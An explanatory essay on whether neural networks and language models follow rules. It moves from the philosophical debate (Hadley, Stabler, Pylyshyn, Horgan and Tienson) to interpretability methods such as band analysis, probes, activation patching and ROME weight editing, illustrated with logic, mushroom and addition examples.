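People can often apply a rule as soon as they hear it. Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, used this fact to argue for explicit representation. For example, a speaker of Evans's language who is told, "From now on, every sentence with *b* in it means the opposite of what it meant before," can immediately reinterpret ten sentences. The networks Hadley had in mind needed a long period of growth or training to embody each rule in their structure. He concluded that people sometimes form an explicit internal representation of a new rule, and that they have general mechanisms for interpreting and following such representations.

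Stabler (1981), in *Issues in the Foundations of Cognitive Psychology*, had discussed a more extreme case that Chomsky suggested to him, in which a creature looks at a grammar for a few minutes and can then use the language. Nothing could rewire its brain that fast, so it must have stored the grammar. But Stabler pointed out that the creature's speed doesn't show whether it executes the grammar as a program or executes some other program that uses the grammar as data, as a route planner uses a map. Hadley's argument doesn't settle this question either.

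The premise that a network needs training for each new rule no longer holds. A language model can follow a rule that it first encounters in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. The text of the rule remains available to attention, so the model certainly represents it as an input, but this representation may not account for the model's answers. When Barman and colleagues put an addition procedure in the prompt, the model got most of the sums right, but usually without following the given steps. When a rule is familiar, the model may instead use a procedure that training has already built into the weights. Hadley's emphasis on rules of *novel structure* is therefore useful, because the weights are less likely to contain a procedure for those.

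Hadley also argued that explicit rule following may be pervasive in cognition, since people have the mechanisms for it. This is the weaker part of the argument, because having the mechanisms doesn't show how often people use them. For example, people who can follow written directions through an unfamiliar city don't necessarily follow any on the way home.

### The dispute over grammar

Speaking one's own language is perhaps the best candidate for a skill that uses rules nobody consults consciously. Chomsky claimed that a grammar is mentally represented and that people use it when they speak and understand. Stabler's thesis separates three things that this might mean, which he called grades of program involvement:

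- At the first grade, a program correctly describes which outputs the system gives for which inputs.
- At the second, the system also goes through the program's steps.
- At the third, a representation of the program controls those steps.

The three grades correspond closely to conforming to a rule, executing it and strongly representing it. The second is easy to satisfy, since Stabler shows that even Mars and the Sun compute a program for Newton's law of gravitation if one interprets their states suitably.

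Stabler's main argument in *How are grammars represented?* (1983) is that hardwired circuits can carry out any program that a program-reading machine can. Evidence that speakers respect a grammar, or even that they go through its steps, therefore cannot show that they have a representation of it. Stabler applied this argument to the three kinds of evidence that linguists had offered and found that none supported the third grade.

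One kind of evidence that people represent grammars was that they understand sentences as the grammar predicts, but a circuit with the grammar built in would do the same. Another was that grammars seem to obey constraints on the form of their rules, and only something written down has a form. Stabler's thesis answers that linguists can restate most of these constraints as constraints on what the rules do. For example, if one group of operations always comes after another, labels on the rules might fix the order, but the order might just as well be built in. The remaining evidence came from children. On one theory, they learn a language by testing possible grammars against what they hear, so they must represent those grammars. But a child might instead have a built-in core grammar with a few settings that experience adjusts.

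Stabler also rejected a test that Zenon Pylyshyn proposed in 1980. Pylyshyn argued that if several processes appear to use the same rules, and a change in one brings a matching change in the others, this is evidence that they all use a single stored statement of the rules. In Evans's language, an injury might stop a speaker from understanding the ten sentences about John and also from saying them. Stabler replied that a shared circuit would explain the matching changes equally well. His reply also limits Evans's test, because patterns of loss can reveal a common component but can't show that it contains a stored statement.

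Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, defended a realist reading of claims about rules. Such a claim is an empirical hypothesis about what is in someone's head, and it can be true or false before anybody knows how to test it. But whoever makes the claim has to say which hypothesis it is. Pylyshyn distinguished several levels of detail at which a theory might match the facts, which Evans's language can illustrate. On the weakest reading, the theory with 20 word axioms only has to get the 100 meanings right. On stronger readings, the speaker must also handle names and predicates separately, or have exactly 20 entries, so that a theory with 100 would be false of her. On the strongest reading, the parts of each axiom must also match separate physical states. In "*a* refers to John", one state would stand for *a*, another for John, and a physical relation between them for "refers to".

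Only the strongest claim makes the axioms *explicitly encoded* in Pylyshyn's sense. He defined the idea with a mapping F from symbols to physical states, which must preserve the structure of complex expressions. For two expressions joined by "and", the requirement is, in slightly simplified notation,

F[P & Q] = R(F[P], F[Q]),

where R is some physical relation, such as occupying neighbouring places in a computer's memory. For "(A & B) & C" the mapping applies twice and gives R(R(F[A], F[B]), F[C]). The machine then has, in effect, the expression written down inside it.

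This definition does not require the encoding to do anything. Program text on the disk of a hardwired chess machine would satisfy it, even if the machine never read the text. Pylyshyn, however, preferred to say that a system knows a rule only when it also uses the encoding to produce the behaviour, which is very close to strong representation.

Pylyshyn took cognitive penetrability as a sign that a system represents a rule explicitly. A process is *cognitively penetrable* if its conclusions change in a rational way when the system learns something new. Pylyshyn contrasted Sherlock Holmes's reasoning, which is penetrable, with early vision. The visual system interprets images as if it assumed that light usually comes from above, but nobody thinks that it consults a statement to that effect, and learning that the light comes from below doesn't change how it works. A lack of penetrability proves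 little, since a process that beliefs can't influence might still use symbols of its own.

Pylyshyn knew of no argument that the rules of grammar are explicitly encoded, though he thought there was good evidence that people encode the structure of the sentences they hear. So by 1988 he and Stabler seem to have agreed about the evidence for rules, and Pylyshyn's complaint was that Chomsky had not said which claim he was making. Stabler had meanwhile designed a computer system that explicitly encodes the principles of Chomsky's syntactic theory and refers to them as it analyses sentences. Such a system is clearly possible, but that doesn't show that people work the same way.

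Later experiments strengthened the case that people encode sentence structure. In one, described in Pereplyotchik's *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension* (2011), people read aloud sentences such as "IBM moved a bigger computer to the Sears store". Afterwards they were more likely to describe a picture with a sentence of the same structure, such as one about giving a toy *to* someone, even though its words and meaning were different. Pereplyotchik also argues that speakers represent the rules, because all the psychologically plausible computer models of comprehension he surveys use such representations, some of them implicit. This argument is less secure because it depends on the models being right about how the brain understands sentences, and Stabler argued that a system could do this without representing rules.

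### Representations without rules

The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson took a more radical view, keeping structured mental representations but denying that rules of the usual kind govern them, even as hardwired instructions. Aizawa (1994), in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument*, explains the view with the generalisation that someone who wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator will go to the refrigerator. This fails if the person has a stroke on the way, but also if she is on a diet or believes that somebody has wired the refrigerator to a bomb.

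A generalisation is *quasi-exceptionless* if only accidents from outside psychology, like the stroke, can cause exceptions to it. Cognitive scientists usually hope to reach such laws by adding psychological exceptions, like the diet and the bomb, as further conditions. Horgan and Tienson thought that the list of these exceptions never ends, and that the laws of thought are therefore *soft*. One of their examples was a basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot. The choice depends on where nine other players are and how fast they are moving, on who is shooting well, on the time left and on much else.

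They also foresaw an objection, which they called the Syntactic Argument. Exact rules govern each unit of a connectionist network. If there are also exact rules about which patterns of activity represent what, the two sets together should yield exact rules about the representations. Aizawa defends this argument with a network of two input units and two output units. One input unit signals a dog on the left and the other a dog on the right, and the outputs mean "flee" or "don't flee". The network can receive only four inputs, so four rules describe everything it does. The first is "if no dog is present, do not start fleeing". Unless the network is damaged, these rules have no exceptions.

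Horgan and Tienson answered with the example of a network that goes into state C when it receives A and into state D when it receives B, where C and D are incompatible. These generalisations don't determine what the network will do when it receives A and B together, since two networks that started from different random weights might both obey them and still differ in this case. Horgan and Tienson think there may be no fact that settles it. Aizawa replies that there is always a fact about what a particular network will do. He is right, but a description in terms of A, B, C and D alone may still leave the answer open.

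A more serious difficulty is that Aizawa's method yields a list of rules, which could run to more than a billion for a network with 30 on-off input units. Horgan and Tienson required rules to be *tractable*, meaning general and systematic enough to make up a program, and said that a mere list of inputs and outputs would not count. Aizawa argues that this requirement doesn't save their position either. He also denies that his method turns a chess player's mind into one huge look-up table, because it gives rules for each step from one representation to the next, including the intermediate steps.

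Whether the rules are general therefore depends on what those intermediate states are. If a network understands Evans's language and nothing between the sentence and its meaning represents anything, the method gives 100 rules. If some hidden units represent John and others represent baldness, it gives rules about those units. The Syntactic Argument guarantees rules of some kind in either case, but we would have to look inside the network to find out whether it has 100 separate associations or a general way of combining words.

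### Three ways to add

The criteria can give different results for machines that add equally well. Suppose a hardwired adder, a stored program and a trained network all give correct sums for whole numbers up to 99, and the rule in question is "if the ones add up to ten or more, carry one to the tens". The hardwired adder has a single carry circuit. The stored program is a text that an interpreter reads line by line. Researchers have tested the trained network's answers but have not yet examined its internal states.

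| Criterion | Hardwired adder | Stored program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong representation | No, only weak | Yes for the interpreter, no for the adding system it runs | Only if a state that represents the rule accounts for the carrying |
| Tacit knowledge | Yes, since one circuit handles every carry | The rule is explicit, which is more than tacit | Only if one mechanism handles the carries |
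| Ease of use | No, since no process can retrieve the rule | Yes, for processes that can read the line quickly | Depends on how readily the network can use the rule |
| Speed with new rules | No evidence, since a new rule needs new wiring | Yes, since the interpreter can run a new text at once | Evidence only if the network follows a new rule without retraining |
| Grade of program involvement | Second | Third | First, unless internal evidence shows more |
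| Explicit encoding | No | Yes | Only if the parts of the rule match parts of some internal state |
| Exceptionless, tractable rules | Yes | Yes | In dispute |

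## First test: state the rule and look for internal states that track it

To find out how a trained network gets its answers, a researcher has to examine its activations, and it helps to decide beforehand what to look for. A search for states that track a rule has five steps:

1. Write the rule in terms of the network's inputs, one condition at a time.
2. List rival rules that give the same answers on the training data.
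3. Construct inputs on which the rivals disagree.
4. Run the network on these inputs and on ordinary ones, with its weights fixed, and record the activations.
5. Look for states that change when one of the rule's conditions changes and stay the same when anything else does.

The second and third steps are easy to skip. Suppose a network learns to add from examples in which every sum with a carry has a 9 in the ones column, as in 19 + 14, and no sum without a carry does. "Carry if the ones digits add up to ten or more" and "carry if there is a 9 in the ones column" both fit these examples, and in these examples any state that tracks one condition also tracks the other. The sum 16 + 17 separates them, because its ones digits add up to 13 but neither is a 9.

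### A network that judges arguments

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in *Connectionism and the Mind*, describe a set of 576 short arguments that they first published in 1991 as a task for neural networks. One of them is "If A then B; A; therefore B", which has the form *modus ponens*. In each argument, the first premise joins two of the letters A, B, C and D with "if…then", "or" or "not both…and". The second premise and the conclusion each contain one of those two letters, and any letter can have a "not" in front of it. Twelve ordered pairs of letters, four ways to place the negations and three connectives make 144 first premises. Each occurs in two valid and two invalid arguments.

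The network receives an argument on 14 input units. Each letter takes two units, plus a third for whether it is negated, and the connective takes two. The first premise therefore takes eight units, and the second premise and the conclusion take three each. Two of the three output units encode the type of argument, such as modus ponens or modus tollens ("If A then C; not C; therefore not A"), and the third encodes whether the argument is valid.

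Bechtel and Abrahamsen trained their own network, which had two hidden layers of ten units, on 384 of the arguments. It then classified 161 of the other 192 correctly, or 84%, where guessing would give 12.5%. They did not analyse its hidden units, so they could not say how it reached its answers.

In 1995, Istvan Berkeley and four colleagues trained a different network, with one layer of ten hidden units, on all 576 arguments and then analysed it. They used *value units*, which respond most strongly to one particular total input and less to anything above or below it. Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes the method. After training, the researchers presented every argument again and recorded each hidden unit's activation. For each unit, they plotted one dot per argument along a line from 0 to 1, according to the unit's activation. On most of these plots the dots gathered in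 a few separate clusters, called *bands*. Researchers usually pick out the bands by eye, and *Banding Analysis*, a page of instructions for software that makes such plots, has the user choose them manually.

Berkeley and colleagues then looked for *definite features*, which are properties shared by all the arguments in a band. A unary definite feature is an input unit that has the same value for every argument in the band. A binary definite feature is a pair of input units whose values are either equal for every argument in the band or opposite for every one. For example, if the second premise always repeats the first letter of the first premise, each of the two units for one letter always matches the corresponding unit for the other, which gives two binary features.

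Hidden unit 8 was the easiest to interpret. It had three bands of 192 arguments each, and the two input units for the connective were constant within each band.

| Band of unit 8 | Arguments | Mean activation | Connective inputs | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1 1 | if…then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1 0 | not both…and |

Most other units were harder to label. In unit 3, 456 arguments fell into a band near zero that had no definite features. Another band held only 12 arguments. In all of them, the connective was "or", the first letter was negated and reappeared in the conclusion without its negation, and the second letter reappeared unnegated in the second premise. "Not A or B; B; therefore A" fits this description. Berkeley and colleagues thought the bands near zero collected whatever the unit's other bands did not respond to.

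### The missing condition

Every valid modus ponens argument put units 2, 7 and 8 in band B and the other seven of the ten units in band A. When Berkeley and colleagues combined the definite features of these bands, they got something close to the rule in a logic textbook.

| Condition for valid modus ponens | Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if…then" | Yes | Yes |
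| The second premise repeats the first letter | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion repeats the second letter | Yes | Yes |
| The second premise is negated just when the first letter is | Yes | Yes |
| The conclusion is negated just when the second letter is | Yes | No |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set. The only "if…then" arguments in the set with the letters in this order are valid modus ponens, where both negations match, and the fallacy "If A then B; not A; therefore not B", where neither does. Checking the second premise is enough to tell these apart, so training didn't require the network to check the conclusion. Like plus and quus, the rules with and without the missing condition agree on every case in the training set.

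They disagree about an argument that the set leaves out:

| Argument | In the training set | Textbook rule | Network's "rule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then B; A; therefore B | Yes | Valid | Valid |
| If A then B; not A; therefore not B | Yes | Invalid | Invalid |
| If A then B; not A; therefore B | No | Invalid | Invalid |
| If A then B; A; therefore not B | No | Invalid | Valid |

The argument in the last row would distinguish the two rules. A researcher could make 48 such arguments by taking each valid modus ponens argument and flipping the one input unit that encodes whether the conclusion is negated. A network with the textbook rule should no longer classify the argument as valid, while one with the shorter rule still should. Berkeley doesn't report this experiment.

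There is some evidence about how it would turn out. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, unit 7 was the only hidden unit whose bands depended on whether the second letter of the first premise was negated, and only when the connective was "not both…and". With "if…then", the unit's activation was about 0.54 either way. The argument "If A then not B; A; therefore not B" is valid and in the training set. It differs from "If A then B; A; therefore not B" only in the negation of the second letter. If no hidden unit responds to that difference, the network must give both arguments the same answer, and so wrongly classify the second as valid. This isn't certain, because some bands had no interpretation, and an unfamiliar argument could produce activations that fall between the bands.

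The missing condition also shows how much the result depends on which inputs are searched for shared features. All 48 valid modus ponens arguments satisfy the textbook's last condition. If Berkeley and colleagues had searched for features common to those 48 arguments, rather than to everything in each band, they would have found that condition and concluded that the network had the complete rule. A definite feature is a correlation among the inputs that produce a certain activation, and the unit may not be responding to that feature.

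Loose wording can also hide the difference. *Elements of Connectionist Cognitive Science*, a later account of the same network, describes the network's rule as one in which the connective is "if…then", the first letter is "identical to" the second premise, and the second letter is identical to the conclusion. This wording has two readings, and neither is the rule in Berkeley's comparison. If "identical" includes the negations, this is the textbook rule. If it applies only to the letters, the rule also accepts "If A then B; not A; therefore not B", which the network correctly rejected.

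### Two networks that classify mushrooms

Some of the logic network's rules were not in any textbook. Bechtel and Abrahamsen mention a default rule that classifies an argument with "or" and no other salient features as a valid alternative syllogism (such as "D or A; not D; therefore A"). Michael Dawson and David Medler found a default rule of this kind in a network that classified mushrooms as safe or unsafe to eat.

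*Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (Dawson and Medler, 1996) reports that a network with only four hidden value units learnt to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. The data contained 8,124 descriptions, based on 23 species and covering 21 features such as odour and gill size, and the network classified all of them correctly after 108 passes. The 4,208 edible mushrooms produced four patterns of bands. In the most common, which covered 4,064 mushrooms, every hidden unit was in its lowest band. Three of the units responded mostly to features of poisonous mushrooms, so the network classified a mushroom as edible when it detected no signs of poison. Each of the other three patterns covered 48 edible mushrooms that resembled poisonous ones, and for these the network combined the activity of two units.

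A person could classify the same mushrooms by asking five questions in order. The first is about odour. Almond or anise means edible, any of several unpleasant smells means poisonous, and no odour leads to the second question, about spore colour. The last three are about gill size, stalk surface and bruising. In a 2000 study described in *Elements of Connectionist Cognitive Science*, Dawson and colleagues rewrote this procedure as nine productions like those in FIXIT. They then trained a second network, with five hidden units, to output both whether each mushroom was edible and which production applied to it.

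Dawson and colleagues analysed this network by treating the five hidden activations for each mushroom as a point in space and sorting the points into clusters. Twelve clusters were enough, and each corresponded to exactly one production. For instance, the mushrooms in one cluster all smelt of almond or anise, which is the condition of the first production. The researchers concluded that they had translated the productions exactly into a network.

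This conclusion seems too strong. The researchers had chosen the number of clusters so that all the points in a cluster produced the same output, and nine of the ten output units indicated which production applied. Once the network had learnt its task, any clusters that met this requirement would therefore each match a single production. Training also ensured that every mushroom in a cluster met that production's condition. The analysis does show that a small number of clusters was enough, so the hidden layer grouped the mushrooms fairly neatly.

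The first network is more informative, because nobody trained it to name a rule. It classifies all 8,124 mushrooms the same way as the five questions, but appears to do so by a different method. A mushroom that smells of garlic, an odour not in the data, might reveal the difference. The second production classifies as poisonous any mushroom with an odour other than almond or anise. If garlic doesn't activate any of the first network's detectors for poisonous features, the network classifies the mushroom as edible by default. The five questions don't classify it at all, since they list specific unpleasant odours and garlic isn't one of them. So even the questions and the productions, which Dawson and colleagues treated as equivalent, are different rules for inputs outside the data.

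### Objections to the band method

*PDP networks can provide models that are not mere implementations* (1997) takes the analysis of bands to show that a network can look very "classical" inside, like a system of symbols and rules. Bechtel and Abrahamsen accept that there is some justification for speaking of rules. But they point out that each hidden unit responds to several aspects of the input, and that several units respond to each aspect. They think this arrangement may partly implement a set of rules without being one. They also suspect that the uninterpreted bands helped the network in ways that a few simple rules would not capture.

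Another concern is that bands may be a product of the value units. Dawson and Medler say that Berkeley and colleagues typically didn't find them in networks with the more usual S-shaped response. *Elements of Connectionist Cognitive Science* reports that later work found bands in some of these networks, and that some networks of value units have none. The method is therefore useful when bands appear, but a network without them may still track something.

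Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, objected to treating bands as symbols. They trained a network with six hidden units to answer 312 questions about relatives in six families, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" Every unit had clear bands, but few bands stood for anything one would naturally name. For the question about Victoria, one unit's band showed only that the answer was not an aunt or an uncle, and another's showed only that the answer was male. A third band narrowed the answer to either parent of someone in Victoria's position, and a fourth narrowed it to a somewhat larger group of parents and spouses. Only one position in the family tree fitted all four bands.

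Even a band with an obvious label could be misleading. Two of the units had bands that occurred only with questions about the fifth family, so an observer could read "family 5" from either. Piercey and Dawson argue that one of these units could not produce the correct family name without the other. An observer who knows which questions cause a band can infer more from it than the network's output units can compute from it.

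This objection counts against calling a band a symbol, but the bands still track the question, because tracking requires only that they carry information about it.

### Probes

Transformers don't have value units, and a single layer can have thousands of activations, so looking for bands one unit at a time is impractical. Researchers usually train a *probe* instead, a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. The commonest kind is linear. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe has a list of weights **w** of the same length and an offset b, and it computes

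p = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The dot stands for a weighted sum, like the one each unit in a network computes. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With activations of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, weights of 1, 2 and −1, and an offset of −1, the total is 0.2 + 1.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, and the probe gives the property a probability of about 0.80. Training the probe changes **w** and b but not the network.

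In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted such probes to k neurons and varied k to see whether a few neurons carried a feature or many did. A probe restricted to one unit can miss a pattern that a plot would show. In the logic network, unit 8 has a separate band for "if…then", but it lies between the other two bands. A linear probe on that unit alone has a single cut-off, so it can't separate the middle band from both neighbours.

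A more powerful probe has the opposite problem, because it may compute the property itself. The condition missing from the logic network's rule is a good example. Let x be 1 if the second letter is negated and y be 1 if the conclusion is negated, with 0 otherwise. The condition holds when x and y are equal. A linear probe that reads only these two inputs computes w₁x + w₂y + b, and this total would have to be positive in the two cases where the condition holds and negative in the two where it fails:

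- Holds: b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0.
- Fails: w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0.

No weights can satisfy both, so a linear probe can't read the condition from the raw inputs. A probe with its own hidden layer can learn it easily and would score 100% on the input units of the logic network, even though those units contain only the two separate negations and the network hasn't yet compared them.

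In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might be in category 7 wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model's training contained no information about the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 percentage points, so its high accuracy is little evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

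Linear probes need such checks too. With 5,000 activations and only 500 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, so its accuracy is informative only on examples it was not trained on. When testing for a rule, those examples should also include inputs for which the rival rules give different answers. A probe for "the ones add up to ten or more" could do well on new sums and still be detecting nines, if the new sums are missing the same cases as the old ones.

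### Validity and plausibility in language models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied how ten language models judge syllogisms, using inputs designed to distinguish between two rules. A model that follows logic should call an argument valid if the conclusion follows from the premises. A model that relies on world knowledge might call an argument valid if the conclusion is true. Many ordinary arguments get the same verdict under both rules. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" does not, because it is valid but has a false conclusion. Neither does "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines", which is invalid but has a true conclusion.

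Their 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 combinations of premises, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They set aside 30% for testing. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, its accuracy depended heavily on whether the two rules agreed:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

On the arguments where the rules agree, the model appears to follow logic almost perfectly. The truth of the conclusion makes a difference of 39.1 points for valid arguments and 30.5 for invalid ones, an average of 34.8. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the average fell to 9.6 points and its overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 94.6%. The models have between 4 and 32 billion weights, so the size of the effect may be different in the most capable systems.

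To find the internal states behind these answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues did not train a probe. They averaged the activations for all the arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted the second average from the first:

**v** = mean(valid) − mean(invalid).

The result is a direction in the space of activations. The same method gave a second direction for statements that the model called true or false. The method has no weights to train, so it is less likely to memorise its examples, but it will still pick up anything that correlates with the labels.

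They compared the directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the two models they examined most closely, the similarity between validity and truth was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the later layers. This might only have meant that both tasks required a choice between two answers, so they repeated the comparison with two unrelated choices: whether a request was harmful, and which of two terms was more general. The similarity of these to validity was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, the conclusion's truth influenced the answers more when the similarity between validity and truth was greater.

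These results are good evidence that the models' judgements of validity and truth share something internally, but weaker evidence about any rule of logic. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the arguments by the model's own answers, so an invalid argument that the model accepted counted as valid. They also took the activations from the last position before the model answered. The direction therefore tracks the model's answer, which the model could reach by applying a rule, by comparing the argument with familiar ones or by checking whether the conclusion is true. Finding the conditions of a rule would require looking for states, probably at earlier positions in the text, that track features such as which terms the premises share and whether the premises begin with "all" or "no".

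The effect of written reasoning supports this reading. Written reasoning greatly reduced the influence of the conclusion's truth, but the validity and truth directions remained about as similar as before, so that comparison did not detect whatever made the models more logical. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the confusion comes from the training data, since most valid arguments people write also have true premises. If so, the models resemble the logic network, whose training set did not require it to check the negation of the conclusion.

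### Tracking the conditions of a rule

In the best case, the researcher finds a state for every condition of modus ponens, including the one about the conclusion, and these states remain accurate on all the arguments that separate the rivals. The network then has information about the argument it is processing, namely which connective it contains, which letters match and which are negated. Cummins's chess system has the same sort of information about the board, but it does not represent its instruction about the queen.

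The pattern of bands that all valid modus ponens arguments share comes closer to representing the rule, because it occurs only when several conditions hold together. But the most natural interpretation of the pattern is "this is a valid modus ponens", which classifies a single argument. The rule covers what follows from any premises of a certain form, including premises the network has never received.

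Probes are also badly suited to finding a rule that a network always uses. Training a probe requires some inputs for which the property is present and others for which it is absent. The connective varies from one argument to the next, but if the network applies the same rule to all of them, there are no inputs for which the rule is absent. A state that represented the rule could therefore be active for every input without the probe detecting it.

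A language model can provide the missing contrast, because it can follow different rules in different prompts. A researcher could define a new symbol as addition in half of the prompts and as subtraction in the other half, keep the numbers the same, and train a probe to tell which definition applies. If the probe succeeded, it would have found a state that varies with the rule. That state might still be only a label that selects a procedure already built into the weights, without encoding any of the procedure's steps. To look for more than a label, the researcher could use rules that share parts, such as "if the first number is even, add" and "if the first number is even, subtract", and check whether the states for these rules share a component that also appears with new rules about even numbers.

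## Second test: change the suspected states and watch the behaviour

A state can track every condition of a rule and still have no effect on the answer, like the unread program text in Cummins's hardwired chess player. The claim that a structure accounts for a capacity is partly about what would happen if the structure were different, and records of an undisturbed network can't settle that. Suppose a state in an adding network is active whenever the ones column carries. The network may use that state to work out the tens digit, or it may get the digit another way, and the records would look the same. To find out which, a researcher has to change the state while keeping the input fixed, which is called an *intervention*.

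### Ablation

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The researcher picks a unit, an attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention step) or a whole layer, replaces its activation with an uninformative value, and counts the resulting errors over many inputs.

It is hard to find a truly uninformative replacement. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and one unit is 1 when the ones column carries and 0 otherwise. Later layers treat anything above 0.5 as a carry. The ones column carries in 4,500 of the 10,000 possible sums.

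| Replacement for the unit's activation | Sums that go wrong |
|---|---|
| Zero | 4,500 |
| The unit's average, 0.45 | 4,500 |
| The unit's value on another sum, chosen at random | About 4,950 |
| Zero, in a network that uses 1 for "no carry" | 5,500 |

Zero is not a neutral value here, because it makes the later layers skip the carry in one network and perform it in the other. The kind of error is more informative than the number of errors. If sums with a carry come out wrong by ten and the others are unaffected, the unit is probably involved in carrying. If all sums are affected equally, the unit may do something the network needs for any task.

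Ablation can also miss a component that matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier work in which researchers ablated a component of a language model and other parts, which normally do nothing, took over its role.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces a state with one that the same network produced on another input. The two inputs should differ in the property of interest and in as little else as possible. For the carry, they could be 38 + 24, which carries, and 31 + 24, which doesn't.

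1. Run the network on 38 + 24, the clean input, and save its activations.
2. Run it on 31 + 24, the altered input.
3. Run it on 31 + 24 again, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores from the three runs.

A suitable score is how strongly the network prefers 6 to 5 as the tens digit, measured as the difference between its raw outputs for the two digits. Suppose the score is 4.0 on the clean input, −2.0 on the altered one and 2.5 after patching. The patch has then recovered

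(2.5 − (−2.0)) / (4.0 − (−2.0)) = 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%

of the difference. So for this pair of sums, the state has a large effect on the tens digit when everything else is as it was for 31 + 24.

Recovering 75% doesn't show that the state holds three quarters of the information about the carry. If the network keeps two copies of the carry, patching either one might recover 75%. Patching in the opposite direction, from 31 + 24 into 38 + 24, might then change very little, because the other copy would still be correct. The percentage also depends on the score. As probabilities of choosing 6 over 5, the three results are 98%, 12% and 92%, so the patch recovers 93%. If the score records only which digit the network prefers, the patch recovers 100%.

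The 75% result also doesn't show what the state represents. The two inputs differ in a digit as well as in whether they carry, so a state that only recorded the 8 could give the same result. A patch from 34 + 24 would be a useful control, since it changes the digit without adding a carry and should leave the tens digit at 5. A patch from 37 + 26, which carries with different digits, should work about as well as the original one. Even if both controls come out as expected, the state represents the fact that a particular sum carries, which is different from the instruction to carry whenever the ones digits add up to ten or more.

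### Editing the weights

A network that applies the same instruction to every sum probably stores it in its weights, because they don't change from one sum to the next. The best-known method for testing weights came from research on how language models recall facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

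They began with a form of patching called *causal tracing*, which uses three runs. In the first, the model reads the sentence and predicts "Seattle". In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes the right answer less likely. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs is that state's *indirect effect*.

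Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the middle layers' MLPs, which are small networks of ordinary units. Restoring their contributions at that token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

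Meng and colleagues then treated the second set of weights in an MLP as a memory that returns a *value* when it receives a *key*. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Find the key for the subject by averaging the MLP's internal activations at the end of its name over a number of texts.
2. Search for a value that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be.
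3. Change the weights so that the key returns the new value, disturbing other keys as little as possible.

A memory with only two weights, 3 and 5, illustrates the last step. The key (1, 0) returns 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and the key (0, 1) returns 5. Adding 4 to the first weight makes the first key return 7. The second key still returns 5, but a key that overlaps with both, such as (0.6, 0.8), now returns 8.2 instead of 5.8. ROME uses statistics about typical keys to limit such side effects.

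Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts. The false answer became more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with a physician, and it still described Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

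Budding's case for tacit knowledge in language models depends on these edits. But the edited component covers less than a person's knowledge of the same fact would. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so both have to be edited. Meng and colleagues also didn't investigate logical or numerical knowledge, where we would expect to find general rules.

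### Where tracing points and where edits work

Meng and colleagues took their successful edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the facts were located there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, reproduced correctly, and editing each one at several layers.

ROME worked at almost every layer tested. On average it achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer except the last. Tracing didn't predict where an edit would work best. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

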